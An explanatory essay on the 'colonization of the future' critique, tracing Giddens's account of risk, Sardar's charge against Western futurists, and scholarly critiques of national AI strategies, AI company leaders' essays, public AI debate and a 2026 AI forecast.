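# The "colonization of the future" critique of AI forecasting and longtermism

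## What did Giddens mean by colonizing the future?

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach certain abilities or have certain effects, and how likely each outcome is. Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. Critics of both have accused forecasters, companies and philosophers of colonizing the future, which means treating it as territory that people alive today may occupy, plan or claim. Some critics use the phrase itself, and others make a similar argument without it.

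The phrase spread in large part through sociology. Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist who later directed the London School of Economics, used it for a habit of mind that he thought typical of modern societies. In *Modernity and Self-Identity*, Giddens (1991) defined modernity as the institutions and ways of behaving that took shape in Europe after feudalism and spread across most of the world in the twentieth century. He called modernity a "risk culture", meaning that experts and ordinary people alike now organize their affairs around what might happen and how likely it is. When they do so, he wrote, "A territory, as it were, is carved out and colonised." He did not mean that life had become more dangerous, since for most people in rich countries it had become safer.

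### From fate to open ground

*Fate, Risk and Security*, the chapter of the book that contains Giddens's full argument, begins with the beliefs that risk displaced. Fate is what the future holds for a person, and destiny is the course their life must therefore take. The Greeks believed that fate, or *moira*, brought doom and death and was older than the oldest gods. People who see the world this way still sow crops with next year in mind, but they believe that the major events of a life have both causes and a meaning in a cosmic order.

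Giddens finds the break first in political thought. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli attributed about half of what people do to fortune and the rest to people themselves. A ruler who compares what different policies would lead to is already working with possible futures, and Giddens treats this as an early sign of a world in which the calculation of risk replaces fortune in almost every field. Machiavelli seems to have had no general word for risk, a notion that entered European thought roughly a century later.

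Giddens then describes the future as a territory. Once people stop believing that events follow a set course, and stop expecting to live as their grandparents did, the future is no longer tied to the past. They know they cannot foresee it, but it is open to them as what Giddens calls a territory of counterfactual possibilities, meaning the things that would happen if they did or failed to do something. Clocks and a worldwide calendar had already marked out this territory, so that a date such as the year 2000, as Giddens notes early in the book, could mean the same thing to all of humanity.

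For Giddens, people colonize the future through risk assessment. He defines a risk as a hazard that people actively assess in relation to future possibilities. The assessment lets them act now on something that has not happened, for example by setting a price or putting money aside. Giddens compares this to a colonial invasion, with counterfactual thinking and risk calculation as the invading force. Firms and governments take part, and individuals also try to colonize the future for themselves whenever they plan their lives.

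The future can only ever be partly colonized, because even in confined settings, actions have results that nobody intended or foresaw. A harder problem for forecasters is that people act on what they learn about the future, and so change it. Giddens's example is the stock exchange. In some theories, share prices depend on how much profit firms retain, but firms' decisions about retaining profit probably depend in part on which theory people hold.

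Giddens calls someone who declines to calculate at all a fatalist. He uses the word narrowly, to mean a person who refuses to take a controlling attitude to the future and is ready to let events come as they may. Fatalism in this sense lacks both the cosmic meaning that belief in fate gave to events and the stoic's strength in hardship. People adopt it within modern society, against that society's main tendency. Giddens thinks most of them know that refusing to think about risks is itself risky, even when they go on refusing.

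### What an insurance premium does

Insurance is one of Giddens's main cases of colonizing the future because it lets people exchange an uncertain future loss for a known payment today. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $200,000, and its records show that one house in a thousand burns down in a year. It should expect about ten fires and $2 million in claims, or $200 per owner. Adding $50 for costs, reserves and profit makes the premium $250. No owner knows whether they will lose nothing or $200,000 that year, but each can budget $250 to cover the risk.

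The insurer relies on the size of the pool, since it doesn't know which houses will burn. If *n* is the number of houses, *p* is the yearly chance of a fire in each, and the fires are independent, the standard deviation of the number of fires is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*). Suppose *p* is 0.001. For 10,000 houses, the standard deviation is about 3, so most years will see between four and sixteen fires, a wide range for an insurer expecting ten. For a million houses, it is about 32, so most years will fall within about 6 percent of the expected thousand.

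So the method needs a long record of similar cases to estimate *p* from, and losses that do not all happen at once. Giddens points out that insurers typically try to exclude whatever does not fit a calculation of probabilities from large samples. They call the excluded events "acts of God", a phrase from the older vocabulary of fate.

In Giddens's account, financial markets use risk to create the "future" that they then colonize. Houses would burn even if nobody sold insurance, but a stock exchange consists of risks that people take on purpose. He thinks futures markets are the best example. A futures contract sets a price today for something to be delivered later, which he describes as mortgaging the future.

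### Risks with no record

Giddens (1999), in *Risk and Responsibility*, a lecture on risk and the law, sorted risks by whether this kind of calculation works on them. External risks strike individuals unexpectedly but occur regularly enough across a whole population for an actuary to predict them. The founders of the welfare state treated sickness, disability and unemployment as external risks. Manufactured risks come from the growth of human knowledge and technology, and past experience is little help in predicting them. He drew the contrast again in *The Second Globalization Debate*, an interview with the online magazine Edge. Insurers have years of data on car accidents, but with BSE, the cattle disease that British consumers feared they might catch from beef, ten or fifteen years could pass before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

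The house insurer would face the same problem if builders adopted a new material that might raise the yearly chance of fire to one in fifty, or might not change it. The premium before costs should then be either $4,000 or $200. The insurer has no table to show which is right, and a larger pool doesn't help, because the same uncertainty applies to every house. Something like this happened to Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Giddens traces its heavy losses in the 1990s to findings about the toxicity of asbestos, among other things, and to a series of natural disasters that climate change may have influenced. Forecasters also have no table for estimating when AI will reach some new ability.

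The 1991 book has a separate term, high-consequence risks, for dangers that arise from the global reach of modern social systems and threaten very large numbers of people. Giddens lists nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, the collapse of the world economy and the rise of totalitarian superstates. He argues that the more calamitous the danger, the less experience anyone has of it, and that if it does happen, it is too late to learn. A simple calculation supports this. Eighty years without a given catastrophe would be almost certain if its yearly chance were one in 10,000, and would still have a probability of about 45 percent if the yearly chance were one in a hundred. Those eighty years are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates, even though they differ a hundredfold.

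Engineers try to make up for the missing record by breaking the event down into its possible causes. For a nuclear reactor they draw a fault tree, which lists every known route to a failure, then every route to each of those, and so on. Giddens objects that the tree includes only the routes somebody thought of, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of human error or sabotage. At the Browns Ferry plant in the United States, a technician broke the safety rules by using a candle to look for an air leak, and started a fire. His other example is a study by the US National Academy of Sciences of food supplies after a nuclear war. The group concluded that damage to the ozone layer would not threaten the survivors' food, because many crops would tolerate the extra ultraviolet radiation. None of its members noticed that the same radiation would make it almost impossible to work in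 the fields.

These stories are good arguments against overconfidence, but they do not show that the engineers would have done better with no estimate, and Giddens does not claim that they would have.

### A description more than a charge

Giddens brought the metaphor to a wide public in his 1999 BBC Reith Lectures, which became the book *Runaway World*. Gros (2006) quotes the passage at length in a blog post about the book, also titled *Runaway World*. In that passage, Giddens says the idea of risk comes into wide use only in a society that "sees the future precisely as a territory to be conquered or colonised". He adds that Western explorers first used the word for voyages into uncharted waters, and that bankers and investors later applied it to time. In 1991 he had instead traced the word through the French *risque* and the insurance trade, but his argument doesn't depend on either derivation.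 For Edge he used a milder image, calling risk "a confrontation with the future".

In this passage, Giddens describes how people think in a society that looks ahead. He accuses nobody, and the territory he describes has no inhabitants to dispossess. He also thinks control has brought real gains. In the figures he cites, about one newborn in seven died within a year in 1907, compared with one in sixty-seven in 1977, after a period that brought treated water, pasteurized milk and mass immunization. He argues in the 1991 book that a life run purely as an exercise in control lacks moral meaning, and by 1999 he was objecting that technological change escapes democratic debate. But he directs these criticisms at institutions in which everyone is caught up. Other writers used the word to describe a wrong done by one group to another. Ziauddin Sardar charged Western futurists with colonizing the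 futures of non-Western peoples, and Roman Krznaric charged the present generation with colonizing the future of people not yet born.

Giddens's definitions also imply that people who warn of catastrophe are colonizing the future, since to say that a technology may kill millions is to assess a hazard in relation to future possibilities. He has some sympathy for them. Anyone who takes a risk seriously has to publicize it, and if the danger turns out to be small, others will accuse them of scaremongering. But an official who stays calm and turns out to be wrong will face accusations of a cover-up. Even a warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards. If a campaign about AIDS persuades people to change their sexual behavior, and the disease then spreads less than experts predicted, the public will ask why anyone frightened them. Giddens sees no way of knowing beforehand whether a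 warning is scaremongering.

In its original form, the metaphor covers both an AI company that promises abundance and a researcher who puts a probability on disaster, because both calculate, and it excludes only the fatalist. It also does not discredit the study of the future. Giddens argues that people who must choose among possible courses of action have to think about where each might lead, so he denies that the popularity of futurology is an eccentric fashion or a modern kind of fortune-telling. He does criticize forecasting in a straight line. He told Edge that many people deeply involved in technology expect the future to be more of the same, and pointed out that nobody had accurately predicted the end of the Soviet Union, not even people who had spent their careers studying it.

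### Did earlier cultures have no idea of risk?

Giddens's account is weakest where it describes non-modern cultures as living by fate. In the 1991 chapter he writes that every non-modern culture gives fate and destiny a central place in its philosophy, and in *Risk and Responsibility* he doubts that any traditional culture had a notion of risk. But Athenian lenders in the fourth century BC could charge more interest on a voyage that ran late into the sailing season, and they lost their money if the ship went down. They were pricing a hazard, though they had no actuarial tables. Giddens's own chapter includes another counterexample. On the Pacific island of Tikopia, a person with a grievance might paddle out alone into treacherous water, where survival depended on how soon the others noticed and responded. He counts this as an organized form of risk-taking, and he grants that gambling is common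 across cultures.

Giddens was not consistent about how widely the claim applies. He told Edge only that "many" traditional cultures lack the concept, while the passage that Gros quotes has "most", with an exception for marginal contexts in the Middle Ages. He also has a reply to counterexamples in principle, because he warns in his introduction that the book relies at key points on ideal types, deliberately sharpened models of a thing's main features, and leaves aside exceptions and countertrends. A few shrewd Athenians would not refute a model of that kind, but a statement about every non-modern culture is a plain generalization, which one good counterexample is enough to refute.

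Giddens acknowledges that farmers have always planned for the next season, drawing on accumulated experience or asking a diviner. He argues that the weighing of alternatives later spread from a few trades to diet, marriage, careers and public policy, while knowledge changed too fast for the last generation's experience to be much of a guide. This claim is hard to test because he offers no measure of the spread. His account of modern life also needs softening, since he concedes that ideas of fate persist and that people assess much of the risk they face by habit, without consciously calculating. The weaker claim is still enough for the metaphor, which requires that people now calculate in nearly every area of life, but not that nobody calculated before.

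## How did Sardar turn the idea into a charge against Western futurists?

Ziauddin Sardar, a British-Pakistani writer on Islam and science, argued in *Colonising the future* (1993) that Western experts were taking parts of the future that belonged to others. Two years earlier, Giddens had described the future as open ground that belonged to nobody. Sardar was criticizing futures studies, which examines possible, probable and preferred futures. He accused a small group of white, mostly American men of turning the field into a tool for pushing non-Western cultures out of the future.

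None of Sardar's 21 notes cites Giddens, so the metaphor may not have come from him. Sardar does cite *Orientalism*, in which Edward Said argued that Western scholarship about the East helped Western powers dominate it. Futurists had also been asking since at least 1975 whether the future could be colonized, according to *The future as a public good*, a paper on foresight in Africa.

### What futurists wanted from the non-West

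Sardar started from a history of futures research by the researchers Masini and Gillwald, who had divided the field into three periods. He asked what futurists in each period had wanted from the non-West. Until the 1960s, futures research was largely a branch of military and intelligence work, and its analysts saw the non-West as a set of possible trouble spots. They looked for newly independent countries that might turn to socialism, and planned development programs to keep them on the Western side.

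In the 1960s and early 1970s, individual writers shaped futures research, and many of them wrote about the environment. Sardar regards the environmental crisis as one the West made for itself. Westerners saw non-Western countries as both a threat and an ideal. The oil exporters' organization OPEC and the Iranian revolution frightened corporations and governments into backing futures research, while other Westerners looked to Eastern religion for a better way to live. By 1993 organizations were commissioning much of the work. The field was acquiring textbooks, reference works and corporate clients, and non-Western people hardly appeared in it except as customers.

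This history is loose. Sardar cites no documents for the military period. He also calls the US Office of Technology Assessment an energy department and lists it among the responses to OPEC and Iran. The office advised Congress on technology in general, and Congress created it in 1972, before the oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979. This error matters because he uses the office to show that fear of the non-West gave the field its official backing.

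### The Columbus affliction and the More syndrome

Sardar named two faults of Western futurists after two Europeans of the age of exploration. Columbus went looking for new lands to exploit because Europe was in crisis. Futurists with the "Columbus affliction" look to the future in the same way, as new territory for technology and business. One example is *What Futurists Believe*, a 1989 study for multinational corporations by Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt. Sardar found the non-West only in its introduction, where Coates and Jarratt ask whether Hong Kong will be different in the next century and what the prospects are for mass marketing in the Soviet Union.

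The "More syndrome" affects futurists who admire other cultures. Sir Thomas More drew on Vespucci's reports from the Americas when he wrote *Utopia* in 1516, and used people he had never met to make a European argument about Europe's ills. Sardar thinks the economist E. F. Schumacher did much the same with "Buddhist economics", repackaging Buddhist thought for Western readers and then offering it to Buddhist countries, which had far better Buddhist thinkers of their own.

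Sardar's longest example is Fritjof Capra, who claimed in *The Turning Point* that modern physics and Indian metaphysics describe reality in similar ways. Sardar relies on a critique by Claude Alvares. Capra likened mystical intuition to the four-dimensional space-time of Einstein's physics. Alvares asks how Capra could know that a mystic's experience has only four dimensions, when dimensions are an analytical tool that means nothing to mystics. The comparison also ties Indian thought to a theory that physicists may revise. If they do, the metaphysics will look out of date even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

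That is a good objection to Capra. But Alvares then says that non-Western cultures treat the mind as a second-class source of knowledge, which is itself a caricature. The Nyaya school of Indian philosophy worked out a detailed theory of inference, and ibn Rushd wrote a defense of philosophy in twelfth-century Spain.

Sardar faults some Western futurists for ignoring non-Western thought and others for borrowing it. His remarks on a study guide by Richard Slaughter, a futurist then at the University of Melbourne, suggest that futurists could draw on non-Western ideas acceptably if they credited the source and treated its thinkers as authorities. Slaughter had described a future "wisdom culture" that would balance reason with intuition and see all religions as one in spirit. Sardar objected that Slaughter took these ideas from non-Western cultures without saying so, gave no example of such a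 culture, living or dead, and cited no non-Western writer, although Aboriginal Australians were struggling to keep a wisdom culture alive nearby.

### Counting the names

Most of Sardar's evidence is counts of who appears in the field's reference works. Edward Cornish, president of the World Future Society in Washington, wrote an early textbook, *The Study of the Future* (1977), which recommends eleven masters to students. All eleven were white, and the only woman was the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Sardar found a couple of women and no non-Western writers among the authors in the book's 119-item annotated bibliography. In June 1992 UNESCO launched a guide to the field for readers worldwide. Its first issue had four bibliographies, on subjects from the environment to peace and culture, which together contained one entry by a non-Western writer, on Thailand.

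For *What Futurists Believe*, Coates and Jarratt recruited ten business subscribers and offered them a list of 125 futurists. The final selection was 17 white men, mostly American, with an average age of 58. Each man's chapter ends with a diagram of the influences on his thinking. None of the diagrams includes a non-Western source, not even the one for Arthur C. Clarke, who lived in Sri Lanka.

Cornish and UNESCO both claimed to introduce readers to thinking about the future in general, so the counts from their works are good evidence of exclusion. Coates and Jarratt's selection of 17 futurists is harder to interpret, because Sardar does not report how many of the 125 they chose from were non-Western. If twelve were, a random draw of 17 would still have missed all of them about one time in six. The reasons Coates and Jarratt gave are better evidence than the number. They left out non-Western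 futurists because American futurists knew less about them, which made past neglect a reason for more neglect. But their main criterion was whether a futurist had something relevant to say to corporations, so their book is evidence of whom corporations wanted to hear. It cannot establish Sardar's conclusion that the field was the exclusive domain of white American men.

Sardar also had to show that there was non-Western work to leave out. He wrote that India alone could have filled several volumes of the UNESCO guide, but he named no titles. The next issue of *Futures*, the journal that published his article, supports him somewhat. It carried short surveys of Indian, South Asian and Pacific writing on the future, according to the contents list at the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library. The surveys also show that a leading journal in the field was willing to print such material.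 Sardar had edited a special issue of *Futures* on Islam in 1991, and he later became the journal's editor.

Sardar weakened this part of his case in an essay first published in 1997 and reprinted in *Islam, Postmodernism and Other Futures* (Sardar, 2003), a selection of his work. He complains that non-Western intellectuals take little interest in the future, and that many non-Western societies almost entirely lack "future consciousness". If he is right, exclusion by Western editors cannot explain the whole gap in the bibliographies.

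In their introduction to that selection, Sohail Inayatullah and Gail Boxwell define the West as a worldview and a set of practices, and say that an Asian nation can be Western in many ways. By that definition, a count of white authors is only a rough measure of Western dominance. A bibliography full of Indian economists could be thoroughly Western, and someone would have to examine its ideas to find out.

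### From citations to national plans

Sardar explains how a list of names could affect whole countries. Scholars gain standing when other scholars cite them. Those who regularly cite one another form what information scientists call an invisible college, which controls a journal or two and writes the guides to the literature. In futures studies the main guide was *Future Survey*, a monthly that summarized new work. Its editor, Michael Marien, scanned the output of more than 150 book publishers and 250 journals, but only in English, and acknowledged that most of it was by Americans and about American problems. Sardar calls *Future Survey* admirable and blames its narrow coverage on practical limits, not bad faith.

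Textbook writers and course designers do not see what the guide leaves out. Third World universities then adopt American textbooks, as they do in almost every subject, and governments hire the authorities whom the textbooks name. Sardar thinks development studies had already gone through these steps, and that its leading scholars ended up writing national development plans. As signs that futures studies was following, he cites Malaysia's Vision 2020, China 2000 and Mexico 2000, which he claims all took their priorities from *Global 2000*, a US government report. The article ends by arguing that orientalism colonized the history of non-Western cultures, anthropology colonized the cultures themselves, development colonized the Third World's present, and futures studies was becoming the tool for colonizing "the last frontier", the non-Western future.

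Sardar's counts support the steps inside the universities fairly well. The step from a bibliography to power over a country is mostly a prediction, and he presents it as one when he writes that it is "only a matter of time" before the experts arrive as consultants. His only current evidence for that step is the three national plans, and his note for them cites *Global 2000* itself, which is not evidence that anyone in Kuala Lumpur followed it. The Malaysian plan's contents also count against him. *Global 2000* warned of crowding, scarce resources and environmental damage. Vision 2020, which Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad launched in 1991, aimed for growth of about 7 percent a year for three decades and called on Malaysia to develop in its own mold. In the 1997 essay Sardar repeats his claim about the plan, yet he also complains that an American encyclopedia ignored Malaysia, a country "involved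 in serious futures planning".

To support the step, a researcher would need to trace a plan through its drafts to find out who wrote them, which foreign reports they used, what changed after the consultants came, and what local people had asked for. A comparison with a similar country that took no foreign advice would also help. Borrowed ideas would not amount to control if the government had been free to refuse them. Control would require some kind of leverage, such as a condition on a loan.

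*The future as a public good* describes cases closer to what Sardar predicted. From the early 1990s the United Nations Development Programme trained civil servants from more than five West African countries to plan with scenarios of five, ten and twenty years. In 1994 the OECD and the Club du Sahel, whose members were mostly Western countries, prepared a vision of West Africa in 2020, with Western experts leading the work. So outside experts did influence how governments planned, but African leaders and teams also worked in the UN program and began to try methods that relied more on local participation. These cases are much stronger evidence about who did the planning than about which policies changed because of it.

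Sardar also expected futures studies to become a respectable academic discipline, with the power to decide whose work counted. That had not clearly happened by 2010. In *Futures-thinking and identity*, a reply to a later article by Sardar, Marien (2010) denied that futures studies was a field, a discipline or even a discourse. Marien was the editor whom Sardar had put near the center of the mechanism, so his denial suggests that the field's gatekeepers had less control than Sardar feared.

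### The replies and the wider charge

Sardar's article is in volume 25, number 2, of *Futures*, although his website and the 2003 selection both list it in number 3. The contents list at the Koninklijke Bibliotheek places it on pages 179 to 187 of number 2, and number 3 begins at page 227. Slaughter's reply starts on page 188, and a second response, Inayatullah's *Colluding and colliding with the orientalists* (1993), comes after it.

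Inayatullah's later essay *Pedagogy, Culture and Futures Studies* (1998) divides futures research into empirical, interpretive and critical work, each with its own assumptions about truth and the future. He asks whether the field's main task should be to take apart the images of the future that powerful people hold, so that others can form their own. This approach puts less weight on who the futurist is, since a critic could examine the assumptions in a forecast from Delhi in the same way as those in one from Washington.

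Sardar meanwhile widened the charge in *Rescuing All Our Futures* (1999), a collection he edited that includes chapters by Slaughter and Inayatullah and opens with his 1997 essay. There he blames two larger forces, globalization and forecasting, as well as the academic discipline. He argues that forecasters, however refined their techniques, select a past and a privileged present and extend them in a straight line, usually toward new Western technology. In his view, people who hear only these forecasts stop thinking of the future as something they could change.

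Sardar is right that forecasters use judgment when they choose which trend to extend, and that their own position can bias that choice. But forecasters can also give probabilities to several outcomes, and Sardar makes bold forecasts himself. He wrote in 1997 that technology had reached a plateau, which was badly wrong. He also used the historian ibn Khaldun's theory that civilizations rise and decline in cycles to predict that the next century would belong to Asia, with India and China starting a cycle that might last a thousand years.

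Sardar proposes many kinds of futures studies, each built on the concepts of a particular culture. Kulinich explains that Sardar wants people to learn to carry their traditions forward, not simply return to the past. Sardar expects that some of this work will not translate between cultures, and he welcomes this as a form of resistance. But it would also make it harder for governments to argue about a common problem, such as a warming climate, in terms they all understood.

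### Foresight without outside planners

*The future as a public good* makes a more practical proposal. Economists call a good public if nobody can be shut out from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Imagining the future meets both conditions. The paper uses "colonization" for a group turning this ability into a club good, through professional associations with entry rules, or into a private good, through experts who charge for it, such as fortune-tellers with crystal balls in the past and research centers with mathematical models today.

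The proposed remedy is participatory action research, in which the people a study concerns help to design it, carry it out and act on what they learn. In futures work, local people start the inquiry and outside researchers serve them. Before they begin, they ask who wants the research, who will own it, who will benefit and how they will know whether it was worthwhile. They may use community theater, photography or recorded stories as well as written scenarios. In a *Jakarta Post* column, *Why the world must take futures studies seriously*, Phar (2026) recommends participatory futures work as a defense against "digital colonialism" and cites Sardar's call for indigenous foresight.

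The paper is openly conceptual and offers no field tests. It also warns that colonial habits can return through foreign funding or through methods that local researchers have already absorbed. Its economic analogy has a gap, because anyone can imagine a future without permission, but a country has one budget and usually one national plan, so influence over them is scarce. Villagers could run an excellent workshop and still have no effect on the ministry that decides where to build a road.

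### Whose future is it?

Giddens and Sardar disagree about what colonizing the future is, and so about what to do. For Giddens, it is a general habit of modern life, shared by everyone who calculates risks, in Kuala Lumpur as much as in London. Sardar objects to one group having the power to do it for others, and he wants those others to plan more. He would see a thirty-year plan that a Malaysian ministry drew up from Malaysian ideas as a way of taking the future back, even though it would count as colonizing the future in Giddens's sense.

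## Do AI strategies, company visions and forecasts colonize the future?

Sardar feared that outside experts would write national plans. Many governments have since written national AI plans, and AI companies publish visions of what the technology will bring. Scholars who study these texts often use two terms from research on science and society.

A sociotechnical imaginary is a vision of a desirable future, achieved through science and technology, that a group shares and institutions publicly support. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Unlike one engineer's hope for cheap reactors, the US government's "Atoms for Peace" program would qualify, because officials with money and authority promoted it.

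Foreclosure means narrowing the futures that people can imagine or choose without arguing against the excluded ones. A government may foreclose alternatives to nuclear power if it only ever discusses how many reactors to build, but not if it argues for reactors over coal, even if it wins. To show foreclosure, a critic therefore has to show that a text omits the alternatives and that people stopped considering them as a result. The critic can establish the omission by close reading, but needs other evidence for the effect on people.

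### Four governments and one story

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared fourteen official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, dating from 2017 to 2021. They found that all four governments made much the same case. The governments described AI as inevitable, and as either a break with all previous history or the latest in a line of industrial revolutions. They argued that their country must have AI because its rivals will or, in the words of a German strategy paper, because "the fast beat the slow". They also argued that the nation needs leadership because nobody knows how things will turn out. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, told a 2018 summit that "we can take hold of the future and make it our own", which is very close to Giddens's image of the future as territory.

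Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the call for leadership fits badly with the claim that AI is inevitable, since leaders can't steer a force that nobody controls. The governments left open how their countries would use AI, but not whether they would. This omission matters because a ministry might reasonably decide that some service works better without AI, and a strategy that assumes AI is inevitable gives it no reason to consider that option.

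Four governments wanted very different things from AI. Germany concentrated on manufacturing, France on health and the environment, and the Trump administration on free markets and the American worker. The Chinese government wanted AI to monitor public safety and help maintain social order. If a single vision had closed off the alternatives, these aims would probably have been more alike.

Bareis and Katzenbach's stronger claim is about lock-in, a change that later people cannot easily undo. They argue that once a government has put money, rules and its reputation behind a vision, the promise becomes a requirement and turning back becomes difficult. They grant that resistance, lawsuits or the fall of a government can still upset the plan. They also note that the American position on AI changed substantially after the 2016 election, which is evidence against strong lock-in. Large investments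 do not always bind a country either. West Germany built a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar at enormous expense and never ran it. Showing lock-in for AI would require finding programs that continued after a government wanted to stop them, and strategy papers don't contain that information.

### What Altman and Amodei wrote

Company leaders are not elected, yet some of them describe the future on a larger scale than any ministry does. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), an essay by OpenAI head Sam Altman, with *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a much longer essay by Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Barkett found four rhetorical operations in both.

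In "self-exemption", a writer denies being a prophet and then prophesies. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. "Teleological naturalization" presents advanced AI as the next stage of history rather than as something companies and investors decided to pursue. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of disputed research in the words "deep learning worked".

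Barkett uses the term "qualified acknowledgment" for admitting a risk and immediately arguing that something else outweighs it. For example, Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Finally, "implicit indispensability" means portraying the company as necessary to the future without presenting it as a business. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice, and neither he nor Altman discusses competitors, revenue or investors. Both shift between using "we" for humanity and for their company.

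This is a perceptive description of the essays, but it is hard to see what Altman or Amodei could have written to escape it. Praise for Anthropic would have looked like advertising, and Barkett treats Amodei's near-silence about the company as a subtler way of making it indispensable. Barkett does offer one test, that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it, and Amodei at least partly passes. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and settles on 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Barkett accepts that the list is a real analytical effort, but thinks its function is to make the optimism look calculated. It could easily do that and still narrow his claims. Altman's case doesn't rest purely on inevitability either, since he writes that "compute, energy, and human will" pave the path to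 the Intelligence Age, which makes the outcome depend partly on what people choose.

Barkett also argues that two competitors with such different reputations would not write so similarly unless their position pushed them to. Two essays are a small sample for that conclusion. Barkett admits that imitation, coordination or shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity, and that there is no comparable firm to contrast them with. Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020, so the two essays are less independent than the companies' rivalry suggests.

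The largest gap, which Barkett acknowledges, is that the method cannot show how readers respond. Barkett therefore calls the essays attempts to establish an imaginary and does not claim that they succeeded. The essays leave out futures in which AI develops more slowly or under different institutions, but nobody can tell from the text whether readers then forget about those futures. To test this, researchers could give one group an essay and another group something unrelated, ask both to describe how AI might develop, and count how many people in each group mention a slower pace or public ownership.

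Other scholars use the colonial metaphor directly. *How the tech oligarchy colonizes our futures* (Chubb and Tutton, *Science as Culture*, 2026) is about technological imaginaries, AI and space colonization.

### Africa in other people's plans

Sardar's question about who writes whose future applies most clearly to the suggestion in Amodei's essay, cited by Barkett, that AI-driven growth could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within a decade. Barkett objects that the world's poorest people appear in both essays as beneficiaries but had no part in deciding what AI should be or which risks are acceptable.

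That objection is separate from whether the projection is right. At market exchange rates, China's income per person is roughly eight times that of sub-Saharan Africa, so catching up in ten years would take growth of about 23 percent a year. An economist in Nairobi can judge that figure as well as one in San Francisco, and would have good reason to doubt it. But checking the figure gives the economist no say over the goal. Amodei chose both the benchmark and the technology, which his company sells.

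Africans have heard offers like this before. In 1949 President Truman described much of the world as underdeveloped and proposed American technical knowledge as part of the remedy. Many later programs wrongly treated Africa as a place with no technology of its own. Kenyans were sending money by mobile phone in 2007, years before this became common in the United States. Africans are also part of the AI industry today, and their problem is less that they are left out of it than that they hold some of its worst jobs. Kenyan workers label data and screen violent content for the industry, and children in Congo dig for minerals that go into electronic devices.

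The goal of surpassing human intelligence also depends on what people count as intelligence. In parts of Zambia, people count social responsibility as well as cleverness. A system could outperform every expert on a test of abstract reasoning and still lack much of what people there mean by intelligence.

None of this shows that Africans reject the future Amodei describes. Many of them want higher incomes, and a foreign critic who turned down growth on their behalf would repeat the fault that Sardar found in Western admirers of Eastern wisdom. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. How much control it gives Africans depends on who drafted it and how far it relies on foreign chips, models and money. Even with an excellent plan, an African government would have little leverage if one American company could withdraw the system the plan relied on.

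### Does urgency crowd out choice?

Critics have made a similar charge about the public debate over AI. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, read 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attributed thirteen to enthusiasts, ten to "catastrophists" and five to critics of both camps. The other three presented several views. The approach comes from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who thought that some political concepts let people occupy the future and mobilize others toward it.

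Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found four groups of themes in commentary on AI. In the first, commentators compare AI with human intelligence and speak of a single "humanity" that it affects. In the second, they describe AI as an agent that may slip out of human control. In the third, which concerns the economy, many enthusiasts assume that competition and growth are the right measures of success. In the fourth, which concerns time, commentators say AI is accelerating toward one destination, so people must act at once. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues think this urgency is especially hard to reconcile with democracy. Parliaments deliberate slowly, and in an emergency power tends to pass to whoever claims to know what to do, which in this case may be the AI companies.

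The technical part of their case has aged badly. To show that commentators exaggerated the speed of progress, they cited GPT-4's weakness at arithmetic and at programming problems newer than its training data, but later models are far better at both. They also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as saying that things had "accelerated unexpectedly", and he now seems to have been right. Their political worry still holds, because a legislature told it has two years to decide has few options, whether or not the deadline is real. But if the deadline is real, the pressure on the legislature comes from the speed of development, and the people who report it are not to blame.

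Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also say that enthusiasts and catastrophists both believe that AI will take over the future. This misreads at least some of the catastrophists. One of their quotations comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone: "If we go ahead on this everyone will die." Yudkowsky wrote this conditional warning to persuade people not to go ahead, and he would have had no reason to do so if he believed that only one future was possible.

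Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, extend the charge to the critics. They compare three manifestos, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalized communities. In their view, each camp narrows the options. People worried about extinction push for centralized control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars treat reform as futile. The last claim does not fit their own example. By their account, DAIR holds that communities can reshape or refuse AI, and critical scholarship helped inform the European Union's AI Act.

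A more general problem with calling this debate foreclosure is that the three camps constantly attack one another in public, so readers of any one camp soon learn that the other positions exist. Each camp may want to close off the others' futures, but it does so by argument, and sometimes by insult, rather than by leaving alternatives out.

Downey (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Visions* that military uses of AI express a colonial desire to "occupy the future" as well as to forecast it. In Downey's account, software infers from surveillance data that someone is probably a threat, and an army responds as though the threat were actual. After a strike, nobody can find out what the person would have done. The essay gives no error rates or case records, so it cannot establish how often this happens. But if an army does act this way, the target never sees the prediction and so cannot dispute it.

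### One forecast, examined

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The criticisms above suggest testing whether this forecast colonizes the future by asking who made it, whether its makers will revise it, whose choices they left out, and who acts on it.

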